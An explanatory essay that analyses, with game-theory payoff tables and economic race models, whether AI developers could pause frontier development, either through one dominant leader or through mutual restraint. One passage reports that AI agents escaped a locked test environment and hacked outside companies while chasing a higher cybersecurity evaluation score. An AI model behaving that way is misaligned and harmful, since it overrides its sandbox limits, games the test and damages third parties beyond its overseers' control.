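# Can AI Developers Pause? One Dominant Leader versus Mutual Commitments among Several

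## What a pause asks of developers, and which game they are playing

An AI pause is a period in which a developer stops making its best AI system more capable. The developers are mostly companies, led by the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), with several Chinese firms behind them. Governments matter too, because they can restrain the companies on their territory and because the United States and China treat AI as a field of national rivalry. Supporters of a pause want time to check that new systems behave as intended and to build defences against their misuse. Their case gained ground in 2026 as the companies handed more of their own research to AI. In June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned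 that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

A developer that stops alone may let a rival take the lead, but there are two ways to avoid this. A single developer might be so far ahead that it can stop, do its safety work and start again before anyone catches up. Or several developers of similar strength might restrain each other, with or without an authority overseeing them. How well either approach works depends on what a developer loses by pausing, and on what each would do if it trusted the others to stop.

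### What counts as a pause

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. A developer pauses when it temporarily stops raising the capability of its best system, though it may keep selling the systems it already has. Pacing is a milder measure in which the developer continues to raise capability, but no faster than safety work advances. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, traces the industry's preference for pacing to a "collective fatalism". If people in the industry believe that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible, they see an indefinite pause as impractical and slowing development somewhat as the best available option.

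A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Near parity means that no developer's lead is long enough for it to do the needed safety work alone. Defection means continuing capability work after agreeing to pause, openly or in secret. A company that never agreed to pause and keeps training is therefore not a defector, however much it damages the pause.

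By the definition above, a company has not paused if it locks away a finished model it judges too dangerous to sell but keeps training the next one. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Withholding such a model keeps its capabilities from the public, but the frontier has already moved, and whether the company is pausing depends on what it trains next.

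Google's releases that autumn illustrate the difference. At the end of September, the company released Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users, and four weeks later it did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Argon 50 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Carbon scored 59 on the same index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google's best system thus gained nine points in a month when the public could use neither model.

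In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. If OpenAI stopped all work on its best system, that counts as a pause, even if it was short and every existing product stayed on sale.

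A pause that covers only releases might suit someone who worries mainly about misuse by customers, but it would not cover testing. The July hacking happened during a test, before any customer was involved. A company can also use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, so it may keep or even extend its lead without releasing its newest system.

A company could release cheaper models during a pause, since they need not raise the capability of its best system. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, matches the score of the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. It is less clear whether a pause would permit using more computing when a model runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores about a point higher on the Intelligence Index when its settings let it work longer on each task. An agreement that capped only training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to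 train a model, would still allow this kind of improvement.

### The five parts of coordination cost

Coordinating a pause takes work even when every developer wants one. They first have to identify everyone at the frontier and everyone who could reach it during the pause. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others, called for a slowdown, and Google's leadership agreed within a day. These companies are all American and could form a leading coalition, in which the few most advanced developers pause together, relying on their joint lead over everyone else. But they would still need to know how far behind the nearest outsider was.

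Developers must then agree on which work stops, how to measure it, and what ends the pause. Pacing is harder to specify than a full stop because somebody has to judge how fast safety work is advancing. Checking compliance is a further burden. It grows with the detection lag, the time between a defection and its discovery by the other parties, because a defector keeps whatever it gains in the meantime.

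A commitment to pause is binding if an outside power, a contract or a technical device prevents developers from breaking it or ensures a penalty if they do. Without a binding commitment, the other developers can punish a breach mainly by resuming their own work, which brings back the race they wanted to end. A non-binding agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off.

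Finally, a developer that pauses while others do not loses technical ground and money. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Those leaders had only talked about slowing down, whereas a company that stopped alone would have to explain to investors why its competitors had not.

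A dominant leader avoids most of the burdens on this list. It has no terms to negotiate, no group to assemble and nobody to punish. It still has to watch its followers, because a leader that misjudges its lead will restart too late. It also bears the last burden alone for as long as it stays stopped. This all applies when the leader is a company. A leading state would first have to stop several rival companies at home, so the United States could be far ahead of every other country and still face all five burdens among its own firms.

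### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of the problem. In both, two developers, A and B, each choose to pause or race. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer.

The first picture is the prisoner's dilemma.

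| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by one point if it races, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own, is for both to race. Each then gets 1, though each would get 3 if both paused.

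The second picture is the assurance game, in which joint restraint is the best outcome of all.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on what B does. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B pauses. Pausing gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, since it earns 4 if B pauses and nothing if B races. Racing gives 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Pausing is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or *p* > 1/2. The game has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice, one where both pause and one where both race. Two developers with the same preferences can end up in either, depending on what they expect of each other.

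The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. A loses one point by pausing when its rival races, and gains one point by pausing rather than racing when its rival pauses. Because the loss and the gain are equal, the threshold is one half. If the lone pauser's payoff were −1 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to two thirds. Any measure that reduces the loss from pausing alone will therefore make pausing easier, even if the measure is never used.

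Which game developers are playing depends on whether they would rather race past a paused rival or pause alongside it. If they would rather race, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is played only once, a developer will race even if it is certain that its rival will pause, so only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, helps. If they would rather pause together, they are in an assurance game, and reassurance that the rival will pause is enough.

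### How a shared risk of disaster changes the game

Adding a risk of disaster to the prisoner's dilemma changes the payoffs from racing. If at least one developer races, there is a probability *d* of a disaster that reduces everyone's payoff to zero. Joint pausing still yields 3. A lone racer now expects 4(1 − *d*), and two racers expect 1 − *d* each.

Once the risk *d* exceeds one quarter, 4(1 − *d*) falls below 3 and racing past a paused rival is no longer attractive. Racing against a racer is still better than pausing, because 1 − *d* remains above 0. The prisoner's dilemma has therefore become an assurance game. At *d* = 0.4, a lone racer expects 2.4 and two racers expect 0.6 each, and pausing is the better choice when the other developer pauses with probability above one half, as in the second table.

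A one-in-four risk is high, but that figure is based on disaster only wiping out a developer's gains. If disaster counts as −6 for each developer, the switch comes at a risk of one in ten. People who take disaster to mean extinction rather than bankruptcy will put the threshold even lower.

But pausing alone never becomes worthwhile in this example, however large *d* grows. If B races, the disaster is equally likely whether or not A pauses, so A would give up its share of the gains without reducing the risk. This assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer adds to the risk, pausing alone makes disaster less likely, and it can be the better choice if the disaster would be bad enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same switch in a formal model with a hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. At low risk a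 firm keeps going whatever its rival does, and at high risk it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

The two developers may also disagree about *d*. Suppose A puts the risk at 0.1 and B puts it at 0.4, with disaster again reducing payoffs to zero. A is then in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever B does. B would pause if A did, but it can predict that A will race, so it races too. B would also race if it wrongly believed that A was unworried. A shared danger therefore helps them pause only if each developer sees it and knows that the other does too.

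### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Three American companies are close together at the top of the Intelligence Index. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra's 57, or about 62. The next day, Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, took third place with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

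Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 held first place on 27 October with 58 points, Google's Carbon took it on 28 October with 59, and Anthropic had it back by mid-November. The order also depends on the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models share the top of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design and finance.

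Google's return shows how suddenly a follower can catch up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the index, Argon scored 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its lighter Flash series. That figure overstates the jump, because the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash had already closed about half of that gap. Still, Google went from 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra to level with it in a single announcement.

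*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far closed models lead open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

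These figures only approximate a lead. They measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas a lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. The count also grows by a day each day until the next release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That applies to followers too, and Artificial Analysis was already testing Kimi a week before its weights became public.

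The visible gaps among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are a few points, and first place changes hands within weeks. A coalition of the three would lead the nearest Chinese open-weight model by roughly three months. Whether that amounts to near parity depends on how long the needed safety work takes, which nobody has established. The coalition has time to spare if the work takes a few weeks, but if it takes a year, neither a single company nor the three together have enough time.

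### What the leaders say they would do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the arrival of AI that matches human abilities. Hassabis said "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that this would take coordination. Amodei, who expected faster progress, said he preferred Hassabis's timelines. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that in a separate interview, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined.

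Sources disagree about who said the panel's most quoted line, which was about a slower pace: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer attributes it to Amodei, and Fudenberg and Koh follow Transformer, but the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript attributes it to Hassabis. The difference matters little, since both men had already expressed the same wish in other words.

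Journalists and analysts have mostly called this a prisoner's dilemma, including Transformer in January, Axios in July and Martin in September. But a developer that wants everyone to slow down and refuses to go first could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because mutual racing is worse than mutual pausing in both. The games differ in whether a developer would pause if it were sure that the others had stopped. Hassabis's "I think so" answers something close to that question, and it is the answer expected in an assurance game. Martin's own account also suggests an assurance game, because in it neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. On that account, each company describes its own preferences as those of an assurance game but fears that its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

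At Davos, Amodei distinguished between slowdown agreements among companies and those among states. He said the obstacle was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an "enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down would be very hard to reach. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the question would become one of competition between himself and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out". He was describing an assurance game between two companies. Between the two countries, he thought trust would not be enough and somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

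Such statements are weak evidence, because a developer that intended to race past a paused rival would have every reason to say the same things in the hope that the rival would stop. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employees' statement published in July, is somewhat better evidence because so many people at competing companies signed the same text. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the frontier.

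The signatories did not promise to stop, and, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, the statement asks no company to slow down at the moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told the magazine that "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one. Not all of them describe the same game. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment beside the statement that, by default, it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to push on, which sounds more like the first table than the second. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that makes sense only in the second. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he wanted the laboratories to start designing those mechanisms themselves before the government became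 involved.

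## When one developer is far enough ahead to pause alone

A lone pause by a dominant leader depends on four conditions: the leader knows how long its lead is, the lead lasts longer than the safety work, followers cannot shorten it in the meantime, and the leader chooses to use it for safety. If the leader misjudges its lead or its followers, a follower could overtake it during the pause. A leader that prefers to use its lead to get further ahead will not pause at all.

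### The arithmetic of spending a lead

A leader that pauses loses a month of its lead for every month it waits. If it has a nine-month lead and needs six months for safety work, it restarts three months ahead. If its lead is only four months, the follower catches up when the leader has done two thirds of the work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that a lab makes up some of the delay because its computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it passes later milestones faster than it otherwise would. But the next milestone still arrives late by the full length of the pause, and a follower whose computing power is growing speeds up too.

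A leading developer can pause for longer than the time by which it is ahead if its follower progresses more slowly. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower has the capability the leader had six months earlier, but needs 12 months to reach the leader's present capability. The leader can therefore pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Both figures are assumptions of the model, and they imply that the follower progresses at about half the leader's speed.

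Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that safety knowledge builds up at a steady rate, so that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. At the same rate, six months cuts it to 60% and three months only to 77%. These numbers are illustrations, because Gan chose the rate to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how much a strict safety regime would help. If safety knowledge does build up this way, each extra month removes some more risk and there may be no point at which the needed safety work is finished. The length of lead a developer needs would then depend on how much risk it will accept.

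None of the three leading American developers currently has a long visible lead. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how the front-runner changed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The three companies' joint lead over other developers is also short. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

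A leader also has to estimate its lead from what followers choose to release. Suppose it thinks leads of 4, 8 and 12 months are equally likely. If it pauses for six months, the follower has a one-in-three chance of passing it before the work is finished, even though the average estimate is 8 months. The leader could watch the follower and restart when the follower comes close, but it would have no warning of a sudden jump like Google's with Gemini 4 Argon.

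### How large a lead full safety requires

Even a leader that can be certain of winning may have to skip some precautions to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

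A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is the most it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting corners does not pay the follower if

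*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge, so it chooses min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, and the world has an even chance of disaster. The follower expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from standing aside, so it gains nothing by cutting its own safety below 0.2 to win. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, which would give it more than the 0.24 it expects from standing aside. The leader can choose full safety if its lead doubles to 0.6, or if enmity halves to 0.3 while the lead stays at 0.3.

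The leader wins in all of these cases, but if its lead is too small, it wins by taking risks that a larger lead would have made unnecessary. The model measures leads in units of capability and lets each team choose only once, so a real company cannot use it to calculate how many months of lead it needs. But the model shows that the required lead depends on how much the followers mind losing as well as on the safety work.

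### More rivals and more information

In the same model, additional teams usually raise the risk of disaster because they shrink the gap between the best two. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, which is high when skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With *n* teams, the gap between the best two is μ/(*n* + 1) on average. If μ and *e* are both 1 and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk if skill matters enough, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

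If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster in the same example falls to 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Without this information, two teams both choose a safety level of 0.5. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which exceeds 0.5 in only a quarter of random draws. A leader that knows it is far ahead can therefore be more careful, but one that knows its lead is narrow is pushed to be less careful, and narrow leads are more common. A leader needs to know its lead to plan a lone pause, but measuring it could make a close race more dangerous.

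Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms in a different way. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the harm from reaching AGI would, on average, outweigh the benefit. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

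Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when the number of competitors is below that critical number and raise it when the number is above. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capability. A policy that only made chips scarcer could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in a market with few firms.

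The models differ somewhat on what one firm's restraint achieves among rivals of similar strength. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that they slow only partly, and that one lab's restraint removes much less risk than the same rule applied to all. A company about level with its rivals could do some good by slowing alone, but it would lose ground to them without getting most of the benefit of a general slowdown.

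### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower stands aside when the leader chooses its safety level correctly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a follower that keeps going. It models two states seeking superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses or races. A state that pauses can still win later, but racing improves its chances.

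Four quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage in computing, research and economic strength. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all. Both states suffer the harm from losing control, *C*, which is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The uncertainty σ is about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. When σ is low, even a small capability gap nearly determines who wins the race.

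Roussel and colleagues assume that a state has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins by racing, and no chance if it wins after pausing. They find four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust", which is the assurance game, each state pauses if it expects the other to. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1).

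| Cost of lost control | No gap (Δ = 0) | Small gap (Δ = 0.1) | Larger gap (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| *C* = 2 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| *C* = 4 | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues conclude that racing dominates near parity, where a sprint is most likely to change who wins. The middle row shows that a small lead can be even worse than none, since two exactly equal states with the same fears could have paused together. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races. The leader then races too, because pausing would cut its own chance from 73% to 38%.

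At a gap of 0.2, the leader keeps a 62% chance of winning even if it pauses and the laggard races. Losing control would be bad enough that the leader accepts those odds and pauses. The laggard still has reason to race, because racing triples its chance of winning, from 12% to 38%, and it risks catastrophe only if it wins. Compared with both racing, this outcome lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6% but makes the laggard much more likely to win.

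If loss of control is four times as bad as a safe win is good, then with the larger gap both developers pause without needing to trust each other. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, seeing this, prefers to pause too. A leader's decision to pause can therefore lead its rival to do the same, but only if the rival is sufficiently afraid of losing control.

The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers and is a rough guess at the chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control. At that risk, with no gap between the states, joint pausing becomes stable once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At a 5% risk, which is closer to the median forecast for human extinction, the harm would have to reach 2.9 times that value. The model also uses the same number for the risk of racing and the speed it gains, so it cannot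 describe a state that races recklessly but gains little speed. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although several companies might be racing inside it.

### Whether followers give up

A leader can pause more easily if its followers give up. Economists studying patent races in the 1980s found conditions in which followers do. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) compares the problem to a running race in which effort is painful. A runner who starts far behind may decide that trying is futile, so the leader can win without running especially fast. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models this as a game in which two players take turns spending money to move towards a prize.

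For example, suppose the prize is worth 10 to each player, and covering *k* steps in one turn costs *k*². The leader is three steps from the finish and the follower is four. The leader could finish in one turn for 9 and still gain 1. The follower would have to spend 16 to do the same, which is more than the prize is worth. It could finish in two turns for 8, but the leader would win before its second turn. So the follower spends nothing, and the leader can take three single steps at a total cost of 3.

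In this model, whether a player is "far enough ahead" depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, its patience and its efficiency. If two players are equally patient and progress grows with the square root of spending, a player who values the prize four times as much can start up to twice as far from the finish and still make the other give up. A government that sees AI as a matter of national survival may therefore keep racing from a position where a company would drop out.

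Discouraging followers also depends on the leader being able to speed up again. The follower in the example gives up because the leader could sprint. If the leader had bound itself not to move for a year, the follower could have taken its two turns without a response. A lone leader that wants to discourage followers should therefore keep the ability to restart, even though an irrevocable pause might look more sincere.

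Followers are harder to discourage when progress is uncertain. Vickers also studied a version in which effort raises only the probability of completing the next stage. Both players work hardest when they are close together and ease off when one gets ahead, but neither stops. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) shows that even a tiny head start can shut a rival out, but competition becomes vigorous again if the rival has a chance of jumping past the leader. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not too far behind stays in the race and relies on risky moves, which in AI could endanger everyone.

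Laboratory experiments weakly support the same conclusion. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players made the most effort when tied. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players who were ahead chose it less often.

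The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice in that experiment was whether the opponent had just made one. The effect of race position was less robust. It was statistically significant in a full analysis of 338 participants that accounted for first-round choices, but not in one that ignored those choices, and the researchers looked for it only after the data did not support their original hypotheses. Participants also chose only between two speeds and could not drop out, so the experiment cannot show how many would have given up. The results suggest that a follower who stays in may take more risks as the gap widens.

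### How followers shorten a lead

A leader's work helps its followers. They can read its papers, study its products and hire its staff. They can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model large numbers of prompts and training a cheaper model on the answers. *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that Google has long complained of rivals doing this.

People who change jobs take with them knowledge of which experiments worked and which were a waste of time. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Google had lost many of its top AI people, including its chief scientist, while Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were gaining on the leaders. Theft is the quickest way to catch up, because a thief who copies the trained parameters of the leader's best model gets its capability at once, even if the leader never released it. Falling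 training costs also put the frontier within reach of more followers, without any copying.

A leader can pause for longer before a follower catches up if the follower relies on copying it and the leader can limit that copying. Suppose a follower is 30 points behind on some capability scale and gains 5 points a month, 2 from its own research and 3 from imitating the leader. If it can keep copying at that rate until it matches the leader's best system, it catches up in six months. If the leader cuts off all copying when it pauses, the follower gains only 2 points a month and needs 15 months. Now suppose the follower can copy only the leader's best public model, which is 15 points ahead of it, and the leader's best private model is another 15 points ahead. The follower reaches the public model in three months and needs another seven and a half to match the private one through its own research,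 or ten and a half months in all.

A leader that needs nine months for safety work would fail in the first case and succeed in the others. Withholding a model can therefore lengthen a later pause. This works only if the follower actually depends on the leader, and a company that looks like an imitator may have good ideas of its own that it has not needed to use. The leader must also keep its secrets, including what its staff know.

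Copying could also weaken the incentive to race. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so none gains anything by hurrying, and in the model all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases come late and leave things out, but the case shows that very fast imitation would not necessarily lead to frantic racing, even though it rules out a lone pause by a dominant leader.

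### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

A secure leader has less reason to hurry, and Gan's model gives an idea of how much less. In it, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Removing only the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90% of the gap between those two risks, or 69% if the racing risk is 25% rather than 75%.

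This supports the idea that a developer without close rivals would slow down in its own interest. The support is limited because Gan inferred the strength of the contest from an assumed racing speed, attributing to competition whatever part of that speed impatience and indifference to other labs' losses could not explain. The model also omits the revenue labs earn from customers along the way, and a leading company may want more of that however far behind its rivals are.

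*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that investors would not let the companies slow down. It cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments that run for years. A company that paused would still owe that money. It could use the chips to serve customers and do safety research, but investors who had paid for rapid progress might well object.

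A leader that intends to pause also need not do so immediately. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an equilibrium in which the leader first races to a chosen distance beyond what safety work can support, then stops. A leader's promise to use its lead to work on safety is therefore hard to judge until the leader names the capability at which it will stop.

### The danger of depending on one leader

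A developer strong enough to pause alone may also be strong enough to dominate everyone else. It could use the most capable AI to take over markets or overpower governments, and no rival could resist. Even a well-meaning leader could misjudge when a system was safe, and outsiders could do little to correct it. The four premises require the leader to be far ahead and to choose safety, but its lead doesn't give anyone else a way to hold it to that choice.

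Fear of domination also makes pausing harder, because a leader needs a larger lead when its followers fear it more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.4 can maintain full safety if enmity is 0.4. If followers come to expect domination and their enmity doubles, the same leader can maintain a safety level of just 0.5. Roussel and colleagues find a similar effect among states. When the winner's advantage is larger, losing control must be worse for pausing to be worthwhile.

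One reply is that a pause gives power away, because the leader lets its followers get closer every month, which a developer bent on domination would be unlikely to allow. This reply is fair if the leader stops improving its best system. It fails if the leader withholds a powerful model from the public but uses it internally to build the next one, because it would then look cautious while its advantage grew.

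Defenders of a dominant leader can also look for ways to let one developer lead without taking everything. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared technology. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, partly because, as UChicago Harris explains, it may encourage private competitors to be more careful. Such a project would still concentrate power, so the government running it would need checks of its own.

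Another option is a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, such promises can in theory bring full safety and leave every firm better off, and firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But the result applies when no clear leader has emerged. A company that expects to win has much less to gain from sharing, so companies would have to make the promise before any of them was far enough ahead to pause alone.

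## When near-equal developers restrain themselves without an enforcer

A company at near parity cannot pause for long by itself without falling behind, but it can watch its rival and respond. That may be enough to hold both back, even without a signed agreement or a government to enforce one. Fudenberg and Koh study this in two papers from 2026. Firms can slow down, stop and restart in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whereas stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin*. In the basic version of each model, a firm sees its rival's choices immediately, but both papers show that delays in seeing them make restraint harder to sustain.

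### A race against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year of racing followed by a year of pausing leaves it where two years at half speed would have. Development itself costs nothing.

Safety also advances, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The safety level is the highest capability a system can have without any risk of disaster. It could represent progress in AI alignment (the effort to make systems do what people intend) or how well institutions have prepared. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below this level. If that firm goes above it, both firms face a hazard that either stays constant or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

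Pacing in this model means moving along the line at speed *g*. A firm that pauses above the line is still in danger until safety catches up, because its systems are already too capable. The firm that is behind adds nothing to the hazard, however fast it moves.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*).

Profit depends exponentially (exp) on progress, so each step forward changes it by the same percentage. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at rate *r*.

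### A worked example

The model's unit of time is arbitrary. The last column of this table shows what illustrative values would mean if one unit lasted ten years.

| Quantity | Value | If one unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit growth from a firm's own racing (α) | 2 | 20% a year |
| Profit loss from a rival's racing (β) | 1 | 10% a year |
| Discount rate (*r*) | 3 | 30% a year |
| Speed of safety (*g*) | 0.5 | Half of full speed |
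| Hazard anywhere above the line | 0.9 | 9% a year |

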